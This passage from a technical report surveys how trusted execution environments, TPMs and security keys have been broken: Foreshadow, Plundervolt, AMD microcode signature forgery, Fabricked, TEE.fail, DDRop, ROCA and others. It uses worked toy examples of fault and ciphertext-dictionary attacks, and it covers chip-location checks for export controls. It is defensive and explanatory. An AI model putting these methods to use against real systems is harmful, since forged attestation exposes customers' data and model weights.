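A distant chip would have to answer each challenge before receiving it. It would have a one-in-two chance of guessing each bit, and so about a one-in-a-million chance of guessing all 20. The chip must also keep its bits secret until the end, or its owner could give them to an accomplice near the verifier.

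### Checking where AI chips are

The same calculation could help enforce export controls on AI chips. Suppose a chip sold to a company in Singapore has been smuggled to Shanghai, about 3,800 km away. Its replies to a server in Singapore would take at least 25 milliseconds, however good the connection. A reply within one millisecond would place the chip within 150 km of the server, which rules out Shanghai but not parts of Malaysia and Indonesia. More servers would narrow the area if they were close enough and the verifier knew their positions. The verifier would also have to repeat the checks, because an owner can move a chip after it passes.

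As introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on export-controlled AI chips. Exporters would also have to report chips they learned had been diverted. In December 2025, NVIDIA described optional software that lets data-centre operators monitor their GPUs, including their location. Press reports said it would estimate a chip's country partly from the delay in communicating with NVIDIA's servers. Optional software can help an honest operator find a missing chip or reassure a regulator, but a smuggler can choose not to install it.

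### Registers of machines

A register can link a processor's unique ID to the organisation that houses the processor, much as Parno's barcode linked a TPM to a PC. In Sakurai's TEE Anchor, a data-centre operator reads the ID from each machine's attestation evidence and signs a certificate for it. A verifier checks the evidence as usual, then checks that its ID matches the one in the certificate. An attacker can copy the public certificate, but evidence from the attacker's own machine contains a different ID, so the second check fails. That check took about five milliseconds on Intel hardware.

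Sakurai compares this with several other schemes.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation, for its own machines | The verifier must trust that organisation's physical security |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel processors only |
| AMD's VLEK, a signing key linked to a cloud provider | AMD and the provider | AMD processors only, and meant for cloud providers |
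| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider, through a TPM linked to the TEE | Slower, and exposed to attacks on TPMs |
| Proof of Cloud | An alliance of organisations with a shared public register | Costly checks, such as witnesses on site, and a majority vote for each addition |

Most of these identify an organisation rather than a building. Proof of Cloud records physical locations and doesn't depend on trusting a single organisation, which makes registration laborious. All of them need a trustworthy way to give verifiers the correct IDs or certificates, a difficulty that participants in IETF discussions have raised. Matching on AMD's ID also fails if the platform hides the ID for privacy.

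TEE Anchor assumes that attackers can't physically reach the organisation's machines, so it doesn't protect against a dishonest employee in the data centre. A stolen machine also keeps its processor ID, and its certificate remains valid until the organisation notices the theft and revokes it.

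## How have trusted execution environments been broken by software alone?

Researchers have broken TEEs without touching the machine by reading secrets left in the processor's caches, making the processor calculate wrongly, and exploiting flaws in its firmware. In the worst cases, they stole an attestation key or made genuine hardware sign a false report.

### Sharing a processor with the attacker

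Unlike an HSM, which has its own processor and memory inside a sealed case, a TEE shares a processor with the software it has to keep out. The host (the machine's operating system or hypervisor) still controls when the protected program runs, when it is interrupted and which memory it gets. It also adjusts the chip's voltage, installs firmware updates and configures the connections between the chip's parts. A TEE has to stay secure even when an attacker controls the host.

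Sharing also creates side channels. A cache is a small memory that holds recently used data. Reading from it is faster than reading from main memory, so an attacker can sometimes tell from timing which data another program has used. If a program looks up row 3 of a table whenever a secret digit is 3, finding out which row it used reveals the digit. Encrypting the table doesn't help, because the attacker doesn't need to know what the row contains.

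### Foreshadow: a leak through speculative execution

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which predates TDX, protects part of a program rather than a whole virtual machine. In 2018 two teams independently found an attack, named Foreshadow, that could read everything inside an SGX enclave.

In speculative execution, a processor saves time by starting work before it knows whether the work is needed or allowed. If the work should not have been done, the processor discards the results, but traces can remain in the cache. Suppose the discarded work used a secret number, 7, to pick one of 256 entries in a table. Entry 7 is now in the cache and loads faster than the other 255, so timing the loads reveals the secret number.

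SGX was designed to return a dummy value to any outside program that tried to read enclave memory. *Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2019) explains that under certain conditions the processor briefly used the real data from its nearest cache instead. The enclave didn't need to have a bug or even be running. The basic Foreshadow attack worked from an ordinary program, although administrator rights made it more reliable.

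Intel used a separate enclave to sign attestation reports. The researchers read the key that encrypted this enclave's stored data and used it to recover the machine's private attestation key. They then signed reports for programs running outside any enclave, and Intel's attestation service approved the reports.

The stolen key undermined trust in other SGX machines too. To protect privacy, SGX reports did not identify the machine that signed them, so a verifier couldn't tell the compromised machine's reports from others. Until Intel revoked the key, an attacker could use it to sign reports for any number of fake enclaves. Someone who intercepted a customer's connection to an uncompromised server could present a forged report and collect the customer's secrets.

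Intel investigated further and found related flaws that could let one cloud customer's virtual machine read another's data. The fixes required updates to microcode, operating systems and hypervisors. *Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2018) adds that the attack leaves no traces in typical logs, so a victim would be unlikely to notice it.

### Plundervolt: errors caused by low voltage

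A processor's power use rises with its clock frequency f and the square of its voltage V:

P ∝ f·V²

Cutting a processor's voltage by 10% saves 19% of the power it uses for switching, and processors run at voltages not far above the minimum they need. *Plundervolt* (Murdock, Oswald and colleagues, 2019) showed that an attacker who controlled the operating system could use an undocumented setting on Intel Core processors to go below that minimum while an SGX enclave was running. Brief reductions of 100 to 260 millivolts caused errors in multiplication but not in addition. The errors arose before the results reached memory, so SGX's memory checks did not detect them.

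One wrong multiplication can be enough to reveal a key. The RSA signature algorithm uses a public number N that is the product of two secret primes. If the primes are 5 and 11, N is 55. In this example, anyone can check a signature by cubing it and dividing by 55, which should leave the message as the remainder. The signature on the message 2 is 18, because 18³ = 5832 leaves a remainder of 2.

Devices often save time by calculating a signature separately modulo each prime and combining the results. Here the two results are 3 modulo 5 and 7 modulo 11. If a fault turns the 7 into an 8, the combined signature becomes 8. Its cube is 512, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 55, instead of 2. The difference, 15, is still a multiple of 5 because the calculation modulo 5 was correct. The largest common factor of 15 and 55 is therefore 5, one of the secret primes, and an attacker can use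 it to calculate the private key.

The researchers recovered complete RSA keys from enclaves in this way, and AES encryption keys by a related method. A program can protect its RSA key by checking each signature before releasing it. Protecting everything else is harder, because the researchers also made bug-free enclave programs use memory outside the enclave. Even the support code for a minimal enclave built with Intel's tools contains 23 multiplications, and an attacker might exploit an error in any of them.

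During a Plundervolt attack, an enclave's attestation report was genuine and correctly identified its code, but the processor then ran that code incorrectly. Intel's fix let the computer's start-up firmware disable the voltage setting and made attestation show whether the setting was disabled. Murdock and colleagues warned that other power-management features might allow similar attacks, and that someone with physical access might still change the voltage on the motherboard.

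### A weak signature check on AMD's microcode

Microcode is low-level code inside a processor that implements many of its instructions. The manufacturer can update it, and the processor checks the manufacturer's signature on each update. Anyone who bypasses this check can change the instructions a TEE depends on.

In September 2024, five Google researchers told AMD that they could get past the signature check on its microcode updates. The signature covers a hash of the update, so it is only safe if nobody can find a second update with the same hash. AMD had computed the hash with CMAC, a function designed to work with a secret key, which gives no such guarantee against someone who knows the key. Every processor needs the key to check updates, so extracting it from one chip exposes all the others that share it. According to Google's explanation, quoted in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification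 Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025), attackers hardly needed to extract the key, because it was an example that NIST had printed in its description of CMAC, and AMD had used it from Zen 1 until at least Zen 4.

In a toy version, the function starts at 0. For each digit of the update, it adds the digit to the running total, multiplies by the key and keeps only the last digit. With a key of 3, the genuine update 2, 5 gives 6 and then 3. An attacker who changes the first digit to 4 gets 2 instead of 6, but can use the key to work out that a second digit of 9 brings the final result back to 3. Because both updates give 3, AMD's signature on the genuine one is also valid for the altered one.

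Google's researchers could write any update for Zen 1 to Zen 4 processors. In their demonstration, they made the instruction that supplies random numbers always return 4. They also made the instruction mark the number as invalid, so that correctly written software would reject it and nobody could use the demonstration for a real attack.

The attacker needs administrator rights on the host, which a cloud provider has. Malicious microcode could expose or alter the contents of an SEV-SNP virtual machine, whose launch measurement would still match because it doesn't cover microcode. AMD replaced the hash function and updated its secure processor to install the corrected check before the main cores could load a malicious update. According to Solar Designer, customers received the fix in December 2024 and disclosure followed in February 2025. The computer maker ASUS had mentioned the fix on a download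 page in January. In April AMD added Zen 5 to the list of affected processors.

### Attacks on confidential virtual machines in 2025 and 2026

AMD's secure processor, a small separate core on the chip, is the root of trust for SEV-SNP. It sets up a table that records the owner of each memory page and stops the hypervisor from changing a customer's pages. The table also protects a page where the secure processor stores each virtual machine's launch measurement and debug setting.

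All of this depends on the interconnect, the network inside the chip that carries data between cores, memory and devices. AMD designed it for performance at a time when computers could trust their start-up firmware and hypervisor to configure it. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* explains that both can still reconfigure it under SEV-SNP, although a customer is supposed to need to trust neither. Researchers at ETH Zurich published three attacks based on this in 2026:

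- **Fabricked**, by Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, in *FABRICKED*, diverts the secure processor's messages at start-up, so the protective entries never reach the ownership table.
- **BreakFAST**, by Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, in *BREAKFAST*, tricks the secure processor into changing interconnect settings that the hypervisor has no permission to change itself.
- **Staleus**, by Schlüter and Shinde (2026), in *Staleus*, makes the secure processor read old data from main memory while the main cores have newer data in their caches.

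Each attack lets the hypervisor alter the page that holds the measurement and debug setting. With Fabricked, a malicious host can wait until the customer has checked a report that correctly shows debugging as off, then switch it on and read the virtual machine's memory. The secure processor encrypts the setting, so the host can't choose its new value, but each change has a 50% chance of turning debugging on. In 1,006 runs the researchers needed 1.97 attempts on average, and the whole attack took about 1.6 milliseconds. The customer's virtual machine can't detect the failed attempts or the final change.

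The host can also start an altered virtual machine and replace its measurement with that of an approved one. The secure processor then signs the false measurement with its genuine attestation key so, unlike in Foreshadow, the attacker doesn't need to steal the key.

*StackWarp*, by Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, describes an attack on AMD processors that interferes with a program as it runs. The hypervisor changes an undocumented setting to shift the stack pointer, the number a program uses to find its working data. The Hacker News (2026) reports that an attacker can use this to recover a 2,048-bit RSA key from one faulty signature, bypass password checks and take control of the virtual machine's kernel.

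Intel TDX has no separate secure processor, so Staleus doesn't apply to it. Schlüter and colleagues could not test Fabricked on TDX because Intel doesn't document how its chips route memory traffic. They cite a review in which Google looked for ways to attack TDX through start-up firmware and found none, but complained about the lack of specifications and source code.

TDXRay, a 2026 attack by researchers at UC San Diego, CISPA and Google, extracts information from TDX through the cache. Before a language model processes a prompt, a tokenizer cuts the text into short pieces and looks each one up in a table. The researchers reconstructed users' prompts word for word by watching how the tokenizer used the cache, without breaking any encryption.

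| Attack | Access needed | What the researchers obtained | Effect on attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | Hypervisor and start-up firmware | Reading and changing all of a virtual machine's memory | Forged measurements |
| BreakFAST | Hypervisor | Debug access to a virtual machine's memory | Forged measurements |
| Staleus | Hypervisor | Reading and changing all of a virtual machine's memory | Forged attestation data |
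| StackWarp | Hypervisor | Keys and control inside the virtual machine | Report stays genuine, but an attacker controls the virtual machine |
| TDXRay | Host software | Prompts sent to a language model | None |

AMD accepted the three ETH Zurich findings but rated two of them as fairly mild. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* gives Staleus a score of 4.0 out of 10, on the basis that it causes no loss of confidentiality and requires precise timing. Schlüter and Shinde report that it always succeeds and lets the hypervisor read a customer's memory. Fabricked's score of 5.9 also assumes no loss of confidentiality, although debug mode exposes everything in the virtual machine. Both scores seem too low for a customer who doesn't trust the host. Customers who do trust their provider have less reason to worry, because the attacks require control of the host. The Fabricked team tested its own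 server rather than a commercial cloud, partly because faulty firmware could have ruined a rented machine.

### Side channels are the programmer's problem

Chipmakers generally fix flaws that let an attacker read or change protected memory directly, but they consider many side channels out of scope. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* responds to research in which a hypervisor spied on virtual machines through features that manage shared caches and memory bandwidth. AMD says all the techniques fall outside the protections it promises for SEV-SNP. Van Bulck and colleagues note that SGX didn't protect against cache side channels either.

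Programmers therefore have to write code whose timing and memory use don't depend on secrets. Specialists already write cryptographic code this way, but an ordinary tokenizer looks up different entries for different prompts, so its memory use depends on the prompt.

### How trust recovers after a patch

After a serious flaw, the manufacturer has to fix the firmware and also give verifiers a way to recognise machines that have the fix. The patch raises a security version number, and the chip derives a new attestation key from its secret U and the version v. In simplified form:

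K = HMAC(U, v)

With U = 20, the toy function used earlier for DICE gives (20 + 4)² = 576 for version 4, which leaves 91 modulo 97. For version 5, it gives 25² = 625, which leaves 43. As with DICE, someone who stole the old key couldn't compute the new one. Programs also have to re-encrypt their sealed data under new keys, because the attacker may have the old ones.

The verifier must then refuse the old version. A malicious host has no reason to install the patch, and its unpatched machines still produce reports with valid signatures. Even if every honest provider updates, a customer is exposed to a dishonest provider until the customer's verifier raises the minimum version it accepts. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) gives minimum values for Fabricked, such as version 5 of the secure processor's SEV-SNP firmware on AMD's newest server chips.

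Updates can take months to reach servers. The ETH Zurich team reported Fabricked in August 2025, and AMD sent fixes for its main server chips to computer makers between 26 November and 15 December. The computer makers had to build the fixes into their own updates before cloud providers could install them. AMD made the flaw public in April 2026. A verifier that required the new version in December would have rejected many honest servers, but each month that verifiers accepted the old version gave a malicious host another month to use it. In 2022, the SGX.Fail project found that vulnerable SGX machines could still get a "trusted" verdict months after researchers had disclosed the flaws.

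AMD's bulletins don't list a minimum version for verifiers to require for BreakFAST or Staleus. AMD (2026) originally listed minimum versions for BreakFAST but removed them on 24 September. On the newest server chips, the fixes for both came in the same firmware package as the fix for Fabricked, so an honest provider that meets the Fabricked minimum has probably installed all three. A dishonest provider might be able to install only the part that raises the version number.

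Patches have fixed individual flaws, but these kinds of attack have continued. In 2025 AMD fixed RMPocalypse, which let a malicious hypervisor corrupt the memory ownership table while the secure processor was setting it up, according to a security page from the server maker MiTAC Computing. Fabricked later attacked the same setup stage in a different way. The ETH Zurich researchers argue that the interconnect's settings involve too many components to test every combination.

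Renewing keys also requires the chip's root secrets to stay hidden. In March 2026 the researcher Mark Ermolov extracted an SGX root key from Intel's Gemini Lake processors by running custom microcode. Intel built that key into the hardware, so no patch can replace it.

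## What can an attacker with physical access to a server do?

An attacker who can open a server may be able to read secrets from its TEE, make the TEE sign a false attestation report or steal its attestation key. The usual tool is an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module to read or alter the traffic. Researchers have carried out these attacks with parts costing between $10 and $1,000. The attacks exploit two weaknesses in how server TEEs encrypt memory.

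### Two gaps in memory encryption

Data is unencrypted inside the processor, which encrypts it on the way to the memory modules and decrypts it on the way back. Intel (2025) explains that its servers use AES-XTS, a method that combines the data with a key and the address where the data will be stored. The same value therefore has a different ciphertext, or encrypted form, at each address, but writing it to the same address twice produces the same ciphertext.

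In a toy version, the digit p at address a becomes

c = (3p + 7a) mod 10

where the 3 and the 7 act as the secret key. Suppose a program allows nine password attempts and stores the number left at address 2.

| Event | Attempts left | Calculation | Ciphertext in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program starts | 9 | 27 + 14 = 41 | 1 |
| The user has entered five wrong passwords | 4 | 12 + 14 = 26 | 6 |
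| The right password resets the count | 9 | 27 + 14 = 41 | 1 |

An attacker who watches the memory traffic sees the 1 come back. If the attacker knows that the program starts with nine attempts, they can infer that 1 stands for 9 at this address. By watching for longer, the attacker can build a dictionary of ciphertexts and the values they stand for. Real AES-XTS encrypts 16 bytes at a time, which allows far too many values for a complete dictionary, but a partial one is enough when a program chooses from a small set of values.

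The processor also doesn't check whether the data is current, a property called freshness. When the count is down to 4, an attacker can replace the 6 in memory with the old 1. The processor decrypts the 1 to 9, and the attacker has nine attempts again. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares this kind of memory to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates.

### Why servers lost the earlier protection

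The first version of SGX, which Intel built into PC processors, closed both gaps. It changed a counter with every write, so writing the same value again produced a new ciphertext, and it detected old data with an integrity tree. Each group of memory blocks in the tree has a check value, each group of check values has another check value above it, and so on up to a single value inside the processor. If an attacker restores an old block, it won't match the check value above it. If the attacker also restores the old check value, the mismatch moves up a level. The attacker can't eliminate the mismatch because the top value is inside the processor, out of reach.

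Chuang, Seto and colleagues write in *TEE.fail* that Intel gave up this design to increase the memory that SGX could protect from 512 megabytes to one terabyte. More memory needs a taller tree, and each read may require the processor to fetch and check a value at every level that isn't already in its cache. As a rough calculation, processors handle memory in 64-byte lines, so 512 megabytes contain about 8 million lines and one terabyte contains about 17 billion. If each check value covers eight items, the tree needs eight levels for 512 megabytes and twelve for one terabyte.

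Even the PC version did not hide which memory addresses the processor used. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) showed that an attacker who watched these addresses could extract most of the sensitive data from two programs running in SGX, the spelling checker Hunspell and the data store Memcached. But the equipment for such an attack cost about $170,000, by an estimate that Chuang and colleagues cite, and defenders of TEEs could argue that few attackers would spend that much.

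### BadRAM, Battering RAM and WireTap

Five later attacks were much cheaper. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory module, and current cloud servers use DDR5.

| Attack | Memory | Method | Cost of equipment | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | DDR4 and DDR5 | A module that misreports its size | Under $10 | Forged AMD attestation reports |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | An interposer that redirects addresses | Under $50 | Access to SGX memory, forged AMD attestation |
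| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | An interposer that watches | Under $1,000 | An SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | An interposer that watches | Under $1,000 | Keys that can forge any SGX or TDX report |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | An interposer that drops writes | $159 | A forged TDX launch measurement, access to TDX memory |

In **BadRAM**, researchers changed the small chip that reports a memory module's size to the computer, so that it reported too large a size. This needed no interposer. Suppose a module has eight places, numbered 0 to 7, but its chip reports sixteen. Addresses 2 and 10 then lead to the same place. AMD's SEV-SNP stops the hypervisor from writing to a customer's address 2, but not to address 10, so the hypervisor can overwrite the customer's encrypted data or put back an old copy. In ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted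 data*, the researchers say they could fake attestation reports and insert a backdoor into any virtual machine that SEV protects.

Some servers were vulnerable without physical access. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* says that an attacker with full control of the operating system could change the size information on memory modules that don't lock it. AMD issued firmware updates for its third- and fourth-generation server processors and recommended using modules that lock this information. Intel's firmware already checked for duplicate addresses before turning on SGX or TDX.

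**Battering RAM** avoided this kind of check because its interposer passes addresses through unchanged while the server starts and redirects some of them only after the checks are over. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, reports that the researchers could read and write any SGX enclave's memory in unencrypted form and falsify the attestation of AMD's confidential virtual machines. KU Leuven, where some of the team work, says the underlying hardware was still exposed after the software fixes that followed BadRAM.

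**WireTap**, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, uses an interposer to record ciphertexts without changing memory, so that an attacker can build a dictionary like the one in the toy example. The researchers used this method to recover an SGX attestation key. They told The Hacker News (2025) that the key lets an attacker pose as genuine SGX hardware while running code unprotected. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, says recovering the key takes under 45 minutes. The WireTap team used a forged report to join the test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that relies on SGX for privacy, and received the secret from which the network derives its keys.

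### TEE.fail: attestation keys from fully updated machines

Battering RAM and WireTap worked only on DDR4 memory. TEE.fail, published by WireTap's researchers a month after that attack, showed that observing memory traffic also worked on the DDR5 memory in newer servers. It affected Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP.

The attacker steals the key by recovering the signing nonce k, the secret number that ECDSA uses once per signature. Signing software works through k a few bits at a time and uses each group of bits to select an entry from a table. Suppose the table has four entries, numbered 0 to 3, and the attacker has worked out that their ciphertexts are 8, 1, 6 and 3. If the software then uses the entries with ciphertexts 8 and 3, the attacker knows that these are entries 0 and 3, so k is 0 × 4 + 3 = 3. The attacker can then use k in the formula from the start of this report to calculate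 the private key, which was 7 in that example. Chuang and colleagues needed to observe only one signature.

The careful programming that defeats cache attacks didn't prevent this, because the software still has to use the selected table entry, and the attacker can recognise that entry's ciphertext.

The researchers took the provisioning certification key, which certifies a machine's attestation keys, from Intel machines. With it, they could certify their own attestation keys, kept outside any TEE, and sign reports with any contents. Because the machines had every available update, Intel's verification software gave the forged reports its best status, "UpToDate". The Ritual engineer says one forged TDX report got this status even though it contained nonsensical measurements.

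The forgery also undermined attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs, although the researchers did not steal an NVIDIA key. A GPU's report doesn't show which machine the GPU is connected to, so the verifier relies on the processor's report about the virtual machine for that link. Once Chuang and colleagues could forge that report, they could attach a genuine GPU report from a different computer. They ran two applications this way, including an interface for a language model, and both passed NVIDIA's attestation without any TEE protection.

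AMD's Zen 5 processors have a feature that stops a hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's ciphertexts, but it doesn't hide memory traffic from an interposer. The researchers extracted signing keys from the widely used OpenSSL library inside a confidential virtual machine. They also took a Secret Network node's private key directly from its SGX enclave and used it to get the network's master key. Better protection for attestation keys alone would therefore not have been enough to keep these other keys safe.

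### DDRop: writes that never arrive

DDRop, which researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google disclosed in September 2026, alters DDR5 memory at full speed. The TEE.fail interposer could only read memory traffic, and it had to slow the memory down so that second-hand equipment could record it. Battering RAM's address manipulation doesn't work on DDR5 because of the new command format. DDRop makes a memory module treat a chosen write as faulty and discard it, and it keeps the module's error signal from reaching the processor. In the password example, the module discards the new value, 6, so the processor reads the old value, 1, which leaves nine attempts.

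The parts for the interposer cost $159 per device in a batch of ten, excluding assembly and research. An attacker can install it in minutes and then needs only control of the server's software. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) calls DDRop the first attack to break the integrity of a fully updated TDX system.

Intel's trusted firmware keeps encrypted tables that determine which memory each virtual machine may use. It first fills each new table with blank entries. DDRop drops those writes, so the table keeps its old contents, which the attacker prepared in advance to connect their virtual machine to any memory they choose. This step works every time. De Meulemeester and colleagues used this step in two ways.

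In one demonstration, researchers started a malicious virtual machine and replaced its launch measurement with that of an approved one. An attacker can write a chosen value because the record holding the measurement is encrypted with the attacker's own memory key. Intel's firmware then produced a valid report containing the false measurement, so the attack didn't require stealing a key.

In the other, they switched a victim's virtual machine into debug mode. The victim's settings use a different key, so, as with Fabricked, the attacker can't choose the new value and each attempt has a 50% chance of turning debugging on. The chance of success within three attempts is seven in eight. The host can then copy the victim's memory in unencrypted form and restore the original settings. The victim keeps running, and its attestation reports look the same as before.

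TDX's default protection mode, logical integrity, prevents neither the debug attack nor the forged measurement. The optional mode, cryptographic integrity, prevents only the debug attack. It stores a short check value with each line of memory, computed from the ciphertext, the address and a key. Data written under the wrong key fails the check, but an old line with its old check value still passes because the calculation includes nothing that changes with time. Cryptographic integrity can therefore protect a virtual machine that is already running, but it can't stop a customer from sending secrets to a malicious one with a forged measurement.

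This agrees with Intel's technical paper, which says that neither mode prevents replay by a physical attacker. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes TDX as hardware that detects replay, but Intel promises detection only against software attacks.

### Should a TEE resist its operator?

Intel and AMD accept that the attacks work but say that TEEs were never meant to stop them. In October 2025, Intel (2025) pointed out that it had described the limits of its memory encryption in 2021, and said it would not issue a CVE, the standard identifier for a vulnerability. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on DDR5. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope.

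AMD has made exceptions. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes from December 2025 for a flaw that could let someone with physical access run code on the secure processor. AMD said the flaw was outside its threat model but fixed it as an extra precaution. A firmware update could fix this flaw, but it can't replace the circuits that encrypt memory.

The chipmakers' documents are consistent, but their promotional language claims more. Intel's Valamehr (2026), in *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies*, says TDX aims to protect workloads "even against compromised hypervisors or malicious insiders". Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that a TEE separates the company that runs a chip from the one that secures it, and can keep a cloud provider from seeing what its customers compute. But some insiders have physical access to the servers.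 Because its threat model excludes physical attacks, a TEE on today's servers protects against an operator's software and remote administrators, but much less against an operator willing to open the machine.

How much this matters depends on who owns the server. A company that rents machines from a large cloud provider and mainly fears hackers or other customers loses little. An AI developer who licenses a model to run on a customer's own servers is more exposed, because the customer is who the developer wants to keep out. A customer who extracts an attestation key could forge a report and get the developer's key broker to release the key that decrypts the weights.

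Blockchain networks that let anyone join with a valid report have the same problem. One such network, BuilderNet, assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions inside TDX. Chuang and colleagues showed that the operator of a BuilderNet server could extract its secrets and trade ahead of users undetected.

### Who can reach the hardware, and why one machine is enough

Besides owners, data-centre technicians, contractors and anyone who handles the equipment on its way there could fit an interposer. SecurityWeek's report on Battering RAM adds law enforcement agencies. At the largest cloud providers, an outsider would have to get past armed guards and biometric locks. Even an insider would find it hard to do the work unnoticed, although TEE.fail takes only about 15 minutes once someone has access. The Ritual engineer argues that a government could more quietly order the provider to hand over data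 that passes outside the TEE.

An attacker can forge reports without entering the victim's data centre by buying a server with a genuine Intel processor, extracting its key at home and using the key to sign reports on any computer. As was possible after Foreshadow, an attacker who can intercept a customer's connection can use such a report to impersonate even a physically guarded server. Intel can revoke a stolen key once it knows about the theft, but the attacker owns the server the key came from and has no reason to report it.

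The Ritual engineer found that an ordinary TDX report from Google Cloud contained no signature from Google showing that the machine was in one of its buildings. Google publishes the firmware for these virtual machines, so someone running it on their own server would get a similar report without needing a stolen key. Microsoft and Amazon do sign a statement that the machine is theirs, for Azure and Nitro respectively. The engineer reports that Google was working on something similar.

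### Defences and their price

A full fix requires new processors. Sakurai says ending the repetition requires changes to the encryption hardware inside the processor, and Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that a microcode update can't make those changes. Future processors could use a different counter value for every write, as SGX on PCs did. An eight-byte counter for every 64-byte line would take up 128 gigabytes for each terabyte of data, though designers can pack counters more tightly.

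Encryption that never repeats a ciphertext would defeat the ciphertext dictionaries used in WireTap and TEE.fail, but an attacker could still restore an old counter together with the old data. Preventing that requires an integrity tree or an equivalent, which adds the extra memory reads that led Intel to drop its tree. If ciphertexts still repeated, an integrity tree would detect the altered memory in BadRAM, Battering RAM and DDRop, but an attacker could still use the dictionaries.

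Some partial measures work on existing machines. Intel recommends cryptographic integrity against attacks like Battering RAM, and offers it on its fifth-generation Xeon processors and on Xeon 6 processors with performance cores. The integrity check values take up space that the memory otherwise uses to correct errors, so the server becomes somewhat less reliable. Programmers can also mix random values into sensitive data before storing it. They have to choose new values for every write, because reusing the same ones just makes the attacker's dictionary larger. The random values also need storage.

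A guarded site makes it harder to fit an interposer, but the customer has to trust whoever runs the site. The verifier also needs a list of known processors, or a register such as Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements, to check that a report came from that site. A list stops an attacker who extracts a key from an unlisted server at home, but not an insider who fits DDRop to a listed machine, because that machine's genuine processor will sign the false measurement.

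Lists also let whoever keeps them decide who may take part. WireTap advised blockchain networks to require permission as well as a valid report, which conflicts with their aim of being open to anyone. If only a correct result matters, having several operators do the same work can replace some of the trust placed in each one, because one honest operator's different answer would expose the others. Sharing secret data among more operators makes it less safe, because each one that holds a copy could open its server and extract the data.

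## How have security keys, phones, TPMs and HSMs been broken?

Researchers have copied private keys out of all four kinds of device. They exploited weak key generation, signing calculations that leak information about the key, drops in voltage, exposed wires and ordinary software bugs. Most attacks on a security key or a PC require the attacker to have the device in hand and open it. The flaws that put millions of devices at risk at once were in code that the devices shared.

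| Attack | Access needed | Equipment and time | Devices affected | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROCA (2017) | Only the public key | $40–80 of computing for a 1,024-bit key, $20,000–40,000 for a 2,048-bit key | Cards, tokens and TPMs with Infineon chips | Firmware update, or a different kind of key |
| TPM-FAIL (2019) | Software on the machine, or a network connection | No special equipment; 4 to 80 minutes locally, 5 hours over a network | Intel firmware TPMs, one STMicroelectronics chip | Intel firmware update, revised STMicroelectronics chip |
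| HSM takeover (2019) | Ability to send the HSM commands | A computer | One manufacturer's HSMs | Firmware update |
| AMD secure processor (2021) | An opened server | About $42 | Server chips from Zen 1 to Zen 3 | None for the start-up code |
| Samsung key storage (2022) | Control of the phone's operating system | Software only | Galaxy S8 to S21 | Software updates |
| faulTPM (2023) | An opened PC | About $195; 2 to 3 hours | PCs with AMD Zen 2 and Zen 3 chips | None for the start-up code; a strong passphrase helps |
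| TPM wiretap (2024 version) | An opened laptop | Under $10; under a minute | PCs that unlock the disk with a separate TPM chip and no PIN | Add a PIN |
| EUCLEAK (2024) | An opened security key | About €10,000; a few minutes, then a day of computing | Older YubiKeys, other products with Infineon chips | New firmware, which for a YubiKey means a new device |

### Keys that could be guessed

An RSA key's public number is the product of two secret primes, which must be large and random, or an attacker can work them out. From 2012 at the latest, Infineon's security chips generated their primes with a method that left a pattern. Researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, with partners in Cambridge and Venice, announced the flaw in October 2017 and called it ROCA, for Return of Coppersmith's Attack.

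In a simplified version, the chip makes only primes that leave a remainder of 1, 7, 13 or 19 when divided by 30. Primes in general can also leave 11, 17, 23 or 29. Suppose the chip picks 37 and 73, so their product, N, is 2,701. The smaller prime can't be above the square root of N, about 52, so an attacker who guesses that its remainder is 7 has to try only 7 and 37. The real method used a far larger divisor, and its primes could leave only a tiny fraction of the possible remainders.

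The pattern also appears in N, because multiplying two numbers that each leave one of the four remainders gives a number that leaves one of the same four (2,701 leaves 1). With the real divisor, an ordinary N almost never matches by chance, so both owners and attackers can quickly identify weak keys.

*Public disclosure*, from the CRoCS laboratory at Masaryk University, counted about 760,000 weak keys in use and estimated that the true number could be 100 to 1,000 times higher. The chips' random number generators worked properly, so better randomness would not have helped. A 512-bit key cost six cents to break, while 4,096-bit keys were impractical to break. Three weeks after the disclosure, CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017) noted reports of more efficient attacks.

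Owners could install an update if their device accepted one, import a key made elsewhere, or switch to elliptic-curve keys, which the flaw didn't affect. Estonia had issued national identity cards with these chips. According to anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017), the country blocked the cards on 3 November and began issuing new certificates, and officials had found no evidence of identity theft.

### Signatures that leak the key

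Elliptic-curve keys have their own weak point, the signing nonce k. Leaking even a few bits of it per signature can let an attacker recover the private key.

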